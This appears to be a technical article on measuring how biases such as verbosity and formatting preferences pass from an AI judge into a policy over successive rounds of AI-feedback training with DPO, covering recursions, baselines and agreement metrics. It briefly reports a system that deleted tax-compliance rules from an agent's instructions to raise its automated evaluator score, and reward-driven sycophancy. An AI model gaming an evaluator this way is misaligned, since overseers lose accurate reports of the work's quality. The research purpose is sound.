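# Measuring bias amplification across successive rounds of AI-feedback training

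## How training on an AI judge's preferences works, round by round

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on an AI system's judgments instead of people's. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022 replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed a written list of principles. Researchers at Google later extended AI labels to summarisation and helpfulness, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

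Developers often train a model on an AI judge's preferences over several rounds. In each round, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge ranks them, and the policy trains on the rankings. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next round. AI judges make systematic errors, such as giving longer answers higher scores, and these errors can affect the policy again in every round. They may grow, fade or stay the same size depending on the details of the loop, so they have to be measured.

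### One prompt through one round

In an invented example, the policy (the language model being trained) writes four answers to the prompt "Why does my wooden door stick in summer?" The answers differ because the model draws each word from a probability distribution. The judge, a language model with a scoring instruction, grades each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the training code averages each answer's grades. Researchers call this use of a language model LLM-as-a-judge, the term used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of such judges and their faults.

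| Answer | Content | Words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct cause (damp air swells the wood), one remedy | 60 | 3.7 |
| B | Correct cause, two remedies | 140 | 4.0 |
| C | Same cause and remedies as B, plus a bulleted list and a summary | 310 | 4.7 |
| D | Wrong cause (loose hinges) | 90 | 2.3 |

The code forms a preference pair from the highest-scoring response, C, as chosen and the lowest-scoring, D, as rejected, and drops A and B. The pair rightly favors a correct answer over a wrong one, but it also favors an answer more than three times as long, which is a doubtful lesson. Nothing in the pair distinguishes correctness from length. Only the comparison of B with C shows the judge's preference for length, since C has the same content as B in 170 more words and scored 0.7 points higher, and that comparison is never included in the training data.

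Real loops look much like this. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, sampled four answers per prompt, averaged three gradings and discarded ties. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, sampled five, and the experiments in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) used eight. The number of samples matters for bias because with more of them the extremes lie further apart, in both quality and whatever else the judge rewards.

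### What DPO does with the pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns preference pairs into changes in the policy's weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to reach the goal of RLHF without a separate reward model. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

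Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy that the loss uses to measure how far the policy has moved. The log-ratio $s(y)$ measures that movement for a single answer and is positive if the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference does. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, commonly 0.1, controls how close the policy stays to the reference, with larger values keeping it closer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

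Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of answer C by 5 and lowers that of D by 5, with $\beta=0.1$ the difference inside $\sigma$ becomes 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the policy still orders it, and here that weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27.

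DPO uses only the order of the judge's scores, so a pair scored 4.7 and 2.3 counts the same as a pair scored 4.7 and 4.6. When two answers are otherwise close, a judge's slight preference for length can decide which one ranks higher, and that pair then counts as much as one with a large gap in scores.

$\pi_0$ is the policy before the first round, and $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$. In round $t$, $\pi_{t-1}$ generates the answers, the judge $J_t$ scores them, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces $\pi_t$.

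### Choices in the design of the loop

Two experiments can both go by the name "iterative DPO" and differ in ways that decide what a bias can do.

Training setups differ in whether the judge changes between rounds. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and instructions throughout, so $J_t=J_1$ in every round. The algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* uses a frozen judge, fixing one reward function before the loop begins and applying it to new samples each round. An updated judge changes with training. In the work of Yuan and colleagues, the policy grades its own answers, so $J_t$ is $\pi_{t-1}$ with a scoring prompt. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, instead retrained a separate reward model in each round. Even a frozen judge can behave differently in later rounds, because the answers it scores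 change. Wang and colleagues report that Google's researchers found that a reward model fitted to the early policy's answers became outdated as the policy moved away from them.

The policy's starting point matters just as much. Each round can train a continued policy, which starts from the last round's weights, or a reset policy, which starts from the initial model. With a reset policy, a bias can reach the next round only through the answers that $\pi_{t-1}$ wrote or through an updated judge. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports iterative DPO runs of both kinds, without a judge. The chosen answers come from the latest model and, in the main version, the rejected ones come from the initial model, so every pair favors the newer style.

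When each round continues training the previous round's policy, the reference model often changes too. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024), the reference is the previous round's policy, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this as typical of iterative DPO. The penalty for moving away from the reference, set by $\beta$, then keeps the policy near $\pi_{t-1}$ rather than $\pi_0$. *TPMM-DPO* also describes the risk that once a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the reference, the distortion enters the next objective.

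"Fresh data" can mean new prompts or only new answers to old prompts. For mathematics, *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* splits a large problem collection into parts and uses about 160,000 prompts per round. For code, it mixes new prompts with the original ones and samples new solutions to both. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training data for their reward model: the latest round's pairs alone, all pairs so far, or a fixed-size sample across rounds. Pooling data across rounds complicates measurement because the data in round 4 then contain answers from four different policies.

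Human labels may enter training once, repeatedly or never. Yuan and colleagues used human-written and human-ranked examples only to prepare the model. Wolf and colleagues supplied new labels in every round, though these came from a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. Human labels can also contain the bias being measured. In the public comparison data that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers people chose averaged 192 words, while those they rejected averaged 160. In a dataset judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the gaps are only loosely comparable, but the chosen answers were longer in both.

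### Bias in the judge and bias in the policy

"The system has a length bias" can mean that the judge rewards longer responses or that the policy writes long ones. These need separate tests, even when the same model is both judge and policy.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* names three forms of judge bias: position bias, where the judge favours an answer because of its place in the comparison; verbosity bias, where it favours longer answers even when they are no better; and self-enhancement bias, where it may favour its own writing. Such biases have persisted through several generations of models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, the judges on average favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The judges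 differed considerably, with GPT-4o-mini favouring long answers 11.3 points more than humans did and Qwen2.5-7B favouring them 1.9 points less.

Policy bias concerns what the model writes when nobody is grading it. For any feature that an answer can have, such as length or bold text, two scores keep the matters apart:

- $b^J_t$, the judge's bias in round $t$: over test pairs that differ in the feature and in nothing else, the share in which $J_t$ ranks the answer with more of the feature higher, minus one half. Zero means no bias, and 0.5 means that the feature wins every time.
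- $b^\pi_t$, the policy's bias after round $t$: the average amount of the feature in $\pi_t$'s answers to a fixed set of test prompts, for example the mean word count or the share of answers with bold text.

The judge's score has a natural zero, but the policy's score doesn't. A 310-word answer may be right for one question and absurd for another, so the policy's score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline such as $b^\pi_0$.

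Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers for each of several formatting patterns, with the answers in each pair identical except for that pattern. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, which makes $b^J$ about 0.40. They then trained reward models and used them to pick the best and worst of five answers for DPO, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that already used bold text and lists heavily. All four resulting policies used more of both, including the one trained with the least biased judge, a reward model that chose bold text in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51.0%.

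Lists became more common, even though the judge's 51% figure for lists, on 200 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. Plausibly, answers with lists also tend to be longer or more thorough, so a judge with no preference for lists themselves still selects them. Some of the rise could be a by-product of better answers. A judge score near zero does not guarantee that the policy's score will stay flat.

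### How the judge's bias passes into the policy

The mathematics behind DPO shows the route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the standard RLHF objective, which maximises reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. The policy that solves it, $\pi_r$, takes the reference model's odds between any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the gap in reward:

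$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]/\beta}$$

Suppose the judge's reward is true quality plus a small bonus for length, $r=q+\lambda\ell$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length in hundreds of words. The exponential then splits into two factors, $e^{\Delta q/\beta}$ for the gap in quality and $e^{\lambda\Delta\ell/\beta}$ for the gap in length. The second factor raises the odds of the longer answer regardless of its quality.

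Suppose the policy at first writes two equally good answers equally often, and one is 100 words longer. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, one round multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, which raises its share from 50% to 62%. If each new round starts from the updated policy and also uses it as the reference, the same frozen judge applies the same factor again, and the share rises to 73% after two rounds and 82% after three. If the policy and reference are both reset to $\pi_0$ before each round, the share is 62% after every round. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the design of the loop.

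The formula is idealised, so it is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward. Real training stops early, and pairs made from the best and worst of a few samples do not follow that model. A reset policy can also drift in practice, because a different model generates each round's pairs.

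Some judge biases barely affect the policy this way. A policy cannot control where its answer appears in a pair, so if the order is random, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. Google's researchers reduced this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Uniform generosity also cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, a generous judge still causes harm by scoring so many answers near the top of the scale that many pairs tie and drop out of the training data.

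A bias toward long answers passes easily from one round to the next, and it is visible in the preference pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model's own log-ratios as the judge's score. In the first round, the average length difference between the winning and losing answers was 1,031 in the paper's units, and adding a length penalty to the reward brought it to −21. Without such a correction, according to the paper, DPO reinforces long winning answers and the next round's answers grow longer.

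Correcting the judge can have side effects in the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a small Llama model on the result, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects appeared in the runs without the penalty. The experiment covers a single course of training, but its lesson also applies to successive rounds. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers cannot establish what a policy will write after optimising against that judge, so both $b^J_t$ and $b^\pi_t$ need to be tracked, and for more than the one feature under suspicion.

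If the judge is updated between rounds, the policy's bias from the previous round, $b^\pi_{t-1}$, can also affect the judge's current bias, $b^J_t$. For example, when the policy and judge share weights, training that makes the policy more verbose may change how the same model grades verbosity. Freezing the judge prevents this, but its measured bias can still shift if the test answers come from the changing policy.

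## Persistence, accumulation and compounding: what counts as amplification

Measuring bias in the judge and the policy after every round produces two series, $b^J_t$ and $b^\pi_t$. A rise in either series may soon stop because the policy is nearing the level that the judge favours, or it may grow with every further round. Papers call both patterns "amplification".

### Five patterns

Let $b_t$ be either score after round $t$. A hypothetical example is the percentage of a policy's answers that end with an unrequested summary. Five simple rules describe how $b_t$ can change from one round to the next.

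| Pattern | Recursion | Effect of each round |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | $b_{t+1}=\rho\,b_t$, with $0<\rho<1$ | Only a fraction of the bias carries over |
| Persistence | $b_{t+1}=b_t$ | The bias carries over unchanged |
| Convergence | $b_{t+1}=b_t+k\,(b^*-b_t)$, with $0<k<1$ | The score covers a fraction $k$ of the remaining distance to $b^*$ |
| Accumulation | $b_{t+1}=b_t+a$, with $a>0$ | The same amount is added |
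| Compounding | $b_{t+1}=(1+g)\,b_t$, with $g>0$ | The increase is proportional to the bias already there |

Here $b^*$ is the judge's preferred level, at which its rankings stop pushing the policy in either direction.

Amplification means that a bias grows over rounds beyond its level on entry to the loop, by more than noise or a real gain in quality can explain. Accumulation and compounding both count as amplification, but convergence counts only if the policy starts below $b^*$. For example, with $b^*=40$ and $k=0.5$, the same judge amplifies the bias of a policy that starts at 10, which rises towards 40, and reduces the bias of one that starts at 60, which falls to 50, 45 and then 42.5.

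Theoretical work on retraining loops mostly describes convergence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a generative model that is retrained each round on whichever of its own samples a selector prefers. The expected reward rises, its variance vanishes, and the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. If the reward includes a bonus for summaries, those outputs will tend to have summaries. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, also uses "amplification" to describe convergence. In that paper, idealised learners converge on a hypothesis that their shared starting beliefs favour.

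Convergence is hard to distinguish from accumulation when the target is far away. If a judge prefers answers of 1,000 words, and the policy starts at 200 and closes 5% of the remaining gap each round, its answers grow by 40, 38 and about 36 words in the first three rounds. Over a short experiment, that growth is nearly constant.

### Four series over four rounds

The table follows the summary example through four rounds under four of the rules, then applies the same rule for two more.

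| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Increments | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Accumulation ($a=10$) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 60 |
| Compounding ($g=0.5$) | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 | 5, 7.5, 11.25 | 75.9 |
| Convergence ($b^*=40$, $k=0.5$) | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 36.25 | 15, 7.5, 3.75 | 39.1 |

The three rising series end round 4 within about 6 points of each other. A paper that gave only the first and last values would show a three- or fourfold increase in bias in each case. The series differ in their increments. Each increment is equal to the one before under accumulation, 1.5 times as large under compounding and half as large under convergence. By round 6, the converging policy has almost stopped changing, while the compounding policy adds summaries to three answers in four.

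Two rounds give a single increment, which fits any of the three patterns. Three rounds give two increments, which are enough to distinguish the patterns if the measurements contain no noise. In the compounding series, the second increment is 2.5 points larger than the first, but if a team scores 400 answers per round, the sampling of answers alone gives that difference a standard error of about 4.4 points. The team would need roughly 5,000 answers per round for the difference to reach two standard errors, or fewer if it reuses the same prompts and their difficulty cancels out. More rounds also help, because the patterns diverge.

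Scoring more answers does not reduce variation between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, trained three types of image classifier five times each with different random seeds. The three types ranked consistently by accuracy, but their confidence intervals for bias overlapped, so it was unclear which type was more biased. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading machine learning conferences and found that 25 gave a fairness result without error bars. In a feedback loop, a chance difference in round 1 can also carry over into every later round of the same run, so the rounds are not independent repetitions.

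The unit of measurement can also change the apparent pattern. In the worked example of the previous section, a frozen judge multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 1.65 in every round. If a policy starts by adding summaries to 10% of its answers, the same multiplier raises that share to 15.5, 23.2 and 33.2% over three rounds. These figures are within a percentage point of the compounding series, but the bias is not reinforcing itself, because the judge's effect on the odds is the same in every round. In the original example, which started from 50%, the same multiplier gives increments of 12, 11 and 9 points, which look like convergence.

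The log-odds scale removes this distortion. For a share $p$, the log-odds are $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, and multiplying the odds by 1.65 in every round adds 0.5 to the log-odds each time, whatever the starting point. On this scale, both series show plain accumulation. Log-odds are the better scale for judging the pattern in scores that are shares, because the idealised DPO formula predicts a constant step in log-odds when the judge is constant. Growing increments in percentage points are weak evidence of compounding, especially when the share is still low.

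Bias compounds if a larger bias in one round causes a larger increase in the next. A series of measurements from one run can be consistent with this causal claim, but confirming it requires comparison runs, for example with the judge frozen.

The constants in the recursions can also change between rounds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a bias towards agreeing with the user and traces it to the learned reward. Optimisation can enlarge the bias but does not create it. Whether agreement grows depends on how the reward treats answers that agree with the user compared with answers that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, the few answers with unusually high reward have the most influence and can reverse the direction of change. A recursion fitted to four rounds therefore describes those rounds but may not reliably predict the tenth.

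### The older meaning in supervised learning

"Bias amplification" already had a meaning in research on image recognition, and it involves no loop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models to label the activity in a photograph and the people taking part, then compared the models' predictions with the training data. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, their bias score is

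$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ counts the images that show the activity with a person of that gender. In the training data, women made up about 66% of the people cooking. In the model's predictions for new images, they made up 84%. The difference, 0.18, is the amplification for cooking, and the average over all activities was 0.05.

The baseline here is the training data. If the model had predicted women in 66% of cooking images, matching that data, its amplification would have been zero, even though the data were skewed. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, says that a model that gives a label to men and women at different rates amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data.

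A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its data by always choosing the most likely label. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of health workers that do not show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds are labelled "nurse". A classifier that picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses, while one that samples labels in proportion to the data keeps the share at two-thirds.

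Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in the 2017 score. It counts only positive associations, doesn't account for how common each group is in the data, and combines two errors: letting a person's gender influence the predicted object or activity, and letting the object or activity influence the predicted gender. On one image collection, Zhao and colleagues' model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. Moving the decision threshold so that the shares matched cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of it came from the model's general tendency to label too many people as men.

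Their replacement measures the two errors separately. For the influence of gender $A$ on the predicted object or activity $T$, it compares

$$\Delta_{A\to T}=P(\hat T=1\mid A=1)-P(T=1\mid A=1)$$

where $\hat T$ is the prediction, and counts a change as positive if it strengthens the association in the training data. A second quantity, $\Delta_{T\to A}$, swaps the roles. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in the images, the 2017 score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people had made matters worse. The separate scores show that gender's influence on the predicted object fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, while the object's influence on the predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049. A single score for a judge and a policy together could hide opposite movements in the same way.

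Later work has also changed how the comparison is scaled. *DPA* (2024) divides the difference between model bias and dataset bias by their sum, so a 10-point rise counts as 0.33 if it is from 10 to 20 but 0.11 if it is from 40 to 50.

Taori and Hashimoto connect the supervised meaning to repeated training. In their loop, each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that a model is never more biased than its own training data by more than $\delta$, which is amplification in the supervised sense. They prove that the total departure from the human labels then never exceeds

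$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

provided that $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does. If models label 80% of the new examples, the limit is $5\delta$.

The limit comes from the fresh human labels in each round, as a simplified version of the loop shows. Let each round's data replace the previous round's, and let $e_t$ be the model's excess bias over the human labels. If 80% of the data is inherited from the last model and the rest is labelled by humans, then $e_{t+1}=0.8\,e_t+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the bias added each round. For $\delta=2$ points, the excess goes 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and converges towards 10. Without any human labels, the factor 0.8 becomes 1 and the excess accumulates by 2 points each round, going 2, 4, 6, 8.

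The supervised score measures the push in one round, and the recursions describe how the effect of that push develops over repeated rounds. The score doesn't transfer directly to AI-feedback training, because preference pairs don't specify a correct proportion of summaries or a correct length. Wang and Russakovsky noted the same gap for sentence completion, where many words can fill a blank and the researcher has to choose the baseline.

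### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to amplify or reduce bias. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model called FitBERT on sentences that pair occupations with pronouns, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. Against a baseline of equal use of "he" and "she", the amplification score for occupation's influence on pronoun was 0.137. Against the frequencies in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data, it was 0.037. Against the shares of men and women in American occupations in 2016, it was −0.125, which indicates a reduction in bias.

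In a training loop, the main candidates for the baseline are the initial model, the first trained round, the judge's preferred level and human preference. For the convergence series, the table gives the policy's score minus each baseline, assuming that the initial model added summaries to 4% of its answers and that people want one in 25% of cases.

| Baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
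|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model (4) | 6 | 21 | 28.5 | 32.25 |
| First trained round (10) | 0 | 15 | 22.5 | 26.25 |
| Human preference (25) | −15 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Judge's preferred level (40) | −30 | −15 | −7.5 | −3.75 |

Measured against human preference, the policy improves in round 2 and every later round is harmful, but measured against the judge's own preference, the policy improves in every round. The judge's preference is the easiest of these baselines to obtain but the worst for detecting harm, because a training loop that works as designed will close the gap between the policy and the judge whether or not the judge is right.

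*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score from an automated evaluator. A faulty label made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like false alarms. The system then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, and the agent's score rose while its work got worse. The system edited a prompt rather than training weights, but the same measurement error can occur when weights are trained.

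In real series, it can be unclear when the loop began. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They called the resulting model generation 0. Each later generation, up to generation 10, was trained on synthetic articles written by the one before, with no judge involved. A classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before this training and 53.7% at generation 0. The share peaked at 67.6% at generation 6 and then levelled off.

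The peak is 34 points above the balanced human articles, 21 above the original GPT-2 and 14 above generation 0. By the 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues apply to their own 100-point trait scores, this would count as amplification against the original model but not against generation 0. Only the last 14 points arose while the model was training on its own output. The 7 points before that came from ordinary training on human text, which made the output less balanced even though the text itself was balanced.

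A study of successive rounds should therefore report at least two changes. The change from the initial model to the first trained round measures the effect of one pass of biased training. Growth after that round measures what repetition adds, and the terms "accumulation" and "compounding" refer to this later growth. Neither change shows whether the policy has become worse for its users. Showing that requires a comparison with human preference or another fixed reference.

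The comparison also needs to show the sign of the difference. Taori and Hashimoto define amplification as the absolute difference between the model's bias and that of the human data. In one of their experiments, 23% of the human-written continuations were toxic, against 14.5% of the first model's and 11.5% of the final model's. The absolute measure therefore rose from 8.5 to 11.5 points, although the model was producing toxic text less often.

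### Hard cases

Answers may grow longer because they are getting better. Suppose the average length rises from 200 words after round 1 to 320 after round 4. To estimate how much of the increase is due to better quality, human raters can pick out pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each round, that they find equally good. If the round-4 answers in those pairs are still 70 words longer on average, better quality does not explain roughly 70 of the 120 extra words, and only that part counts towards amplification. Raters who themselves favour long answers will mistake some of the padding for quality, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

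A model can improve in quality while becoming more biased. Taori and Hashimoto trained image classifiers over 90 rounds on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its accuracy rose by 1.6 points and the share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 points. The accuracy gain came from having more data, and the increase in bias came from the feedback.

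Another awkward case is a bias that jumps once and stays. Suppose a policy goes from 2% in the initial model to 20% after round 1, when it takes on the judge's bias, and then remains at 20%. By the definitions here this is persistence, since the bias entered at 20% and repetition added nothing. The reset policy in the idealised example behaves this way. Roe and colleagues observed something similar when they restarted each cycle of DPO from the initial model. Only one configuration showed amplification, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. A persistent bias of 20% will neither grow nor shrink with more rounds, but it can still do more damage than a bias that doubles from 1% to 2%.

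The judge's bias can also grow while the policy's stays flat. An updated judge might prefer the answer with a summary 5 points more often than chance in round 1 and 25 points more often in round 4, while the policy keeps adding summaries to 10% of its answers. This can happen if the policy's answers to any one prompt either all have a summary or all lack one. No preference pair then differs in that respect, so the judge's preference for summaries never reaches the training data. The same pattern is expected for position bias, which barely reaches the policy. This pattern counts as amplification in the judge and persistence in the policy. The judge's stronger preference could still affect training later if the policy's answers start to vary or if another team uses the same judge on a different policy.

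Ceilings cause the most trouble in practice. A share cannot pass 100%, so the compounding series, which would reach 114% in round 7, has to flatten and will then look like convergence. Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photographs of people shows the effect. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds with mostly model-written labels it did so 97% of the time. Feedback added 7 percentage points, compared with about 20 from the first training, but on the log-odds scale it added almost as much as the first training had. The ratio of female to male labels went from 2.3 to 1 in the data to 9 to 1 in the first model and 32 to 1 at the end.

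Log-odds are imprecise very close to 100%, where a handful of answers determines the value, so it is safer to choose a measure that can still rise. For the policy, this could be the number of bold phrases per answer, which can keep rising after every answer has at least one. For the judge, researchers can make the test pairs harder. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo already picked the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.5% of the time, which leaves little room for an increase. If the bold version also contains a factual error, the judge will pick it less often at first, and a later increase will be visible.

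## Agreement between the judge and held-out human labels

The simplest way to check the judge against human preference is to compare its verdicts with held-out human labels, which are human preference judgments never used in training. This comparison can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the judge's own scores. If the judge agrees with those labels less after each round, it is making more errors. However, agreement is poorly suited to finding a particular bias because it counts errors regardless of their direction.

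### Scoring agreement

In the earlier example about a sticking door, the judge ranked the four answers C, B, A, D. Suppose a human rater who dislikes padding ranks them B, A, C, D. Four answers make six pairs, and the judge and the rater agree on the order of four of them. They disagree about C against A and C against B.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs that the judge orders as people do | 4/6, or 67% |
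| Exact match | Share of prompts on which the judge's whole ranking equals the human one | 0 of 1 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in agreement minus pairs in disagreement, divided by all pairs | 0.33 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | $1-6\sum d^2/[n(n^2-1)]$, where $d$ is the gap between an answer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of answers | 0.40 |

Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are rank correlations that range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, $\tau$ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information beyond that accuracy.

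Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the judge and the rater gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. When the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is more useful for accept-or-reject verdicts, where a lenient judge often agrees with people by chance.

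Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, asked a small Llama model to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people labelled 200 answers per dataset, and another AI model settled their disagreements. On one dataset the two people agreed on 85% of answers, a kappa of 0.69, and the resulting consensus accepted 56.5%. The judge did much worse:

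| Worked examples in the prompt | Judge accepts | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| Two accepted, two rejected | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.20 |

The judge given mostly accepted examples has slightly higher agreement and kappa than the judge given balanced examples. But it accepts far too many answers, and nearly all of its errors are answers it should have rejected.

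The direction of the judge's mistakes matters a great deal in training. Suppose the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in the other 50. One judge makes ten mistakes in each half, while another makes all twenty of its mistakes where the shorter answer is better. Both are 80% accurate, but the first chooses the longer answer in 50 pairs and the second in 70. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) derives why equally accurate judges can affect training differently. Flipping one label changes the DPO gradient by $\beta\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability margin between the two answers, relative to the reference model, so the effect of a mistake depends on the pair. Mistakes partly cancel when they are scattered over unrelated features but add up when they all favour length. A team tracking agreement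 should also count, in each round, how many of the judge's disagreements with people favoured the longer answer.

### Ties

The way ties are counted can change a judge's accuracy score more than a round of training does. Suppose that in round 1 a judge scores 20 of 100 pairs as ties and orders 64 of the other 80 correctly. In round 4 it scores 40 pairs as ties and orders 48 of the other 60 correctly. Excluding ties gives an accuracy of 80% in both rounds, while counting them as errors gives 64% in round 1 and 48% in round 4.

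| Rule for the judge's ties | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 80% |
| Count each as half correct | 74% | 68% |
| Count each as an error | 64% | 48% |

Half credit for a judge's tie is a sensible default because it equals the accuracy expected if a coin toss broke the tie. The share of ties should also be on its own line in the results. When the human labels are tied, the pair has no right answer, so an accuracy score has to leave it out. Those pairs are still worth keeping, and the *PRIMEAPE* benchmark used them to expose judges' preference for longer answers.

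A judge that compares two answers directly can also reverse its verdict when their order is swapped. Yuan and colleagues counted such reversals as ties in their GPT-4 evaluations of the policy. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, averaged both orders and scored unreadable verdicts as wrong. When unreadable verdicts are scored this way, a judge that stops following the required output format appears to lose accuracy even if its preferences are unchanged.

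### The Self-Rewarding experiment

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues published an early series of agreement scores over successive rounds. They started from Llama 2 70B, which is now several generations old. They trained the first model in their series, $M_1$, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a preliminary model grade answers from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people ranked several human-written answers to each prompt. They kept the gradings whose order matched the human ranking.

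$M_1$ then wrote and graded answers to new prompts, and DPO on the resulting pairs produced $M_2$. Repeating the step with $M_2$ produced $M_3$. The series has three models but only two rounds of AI feedback, and $M_1$ corresponds to $\pi_0$. To test each model as a judge, the researchers held back 541 examples from Open Assistant, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt.

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
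|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
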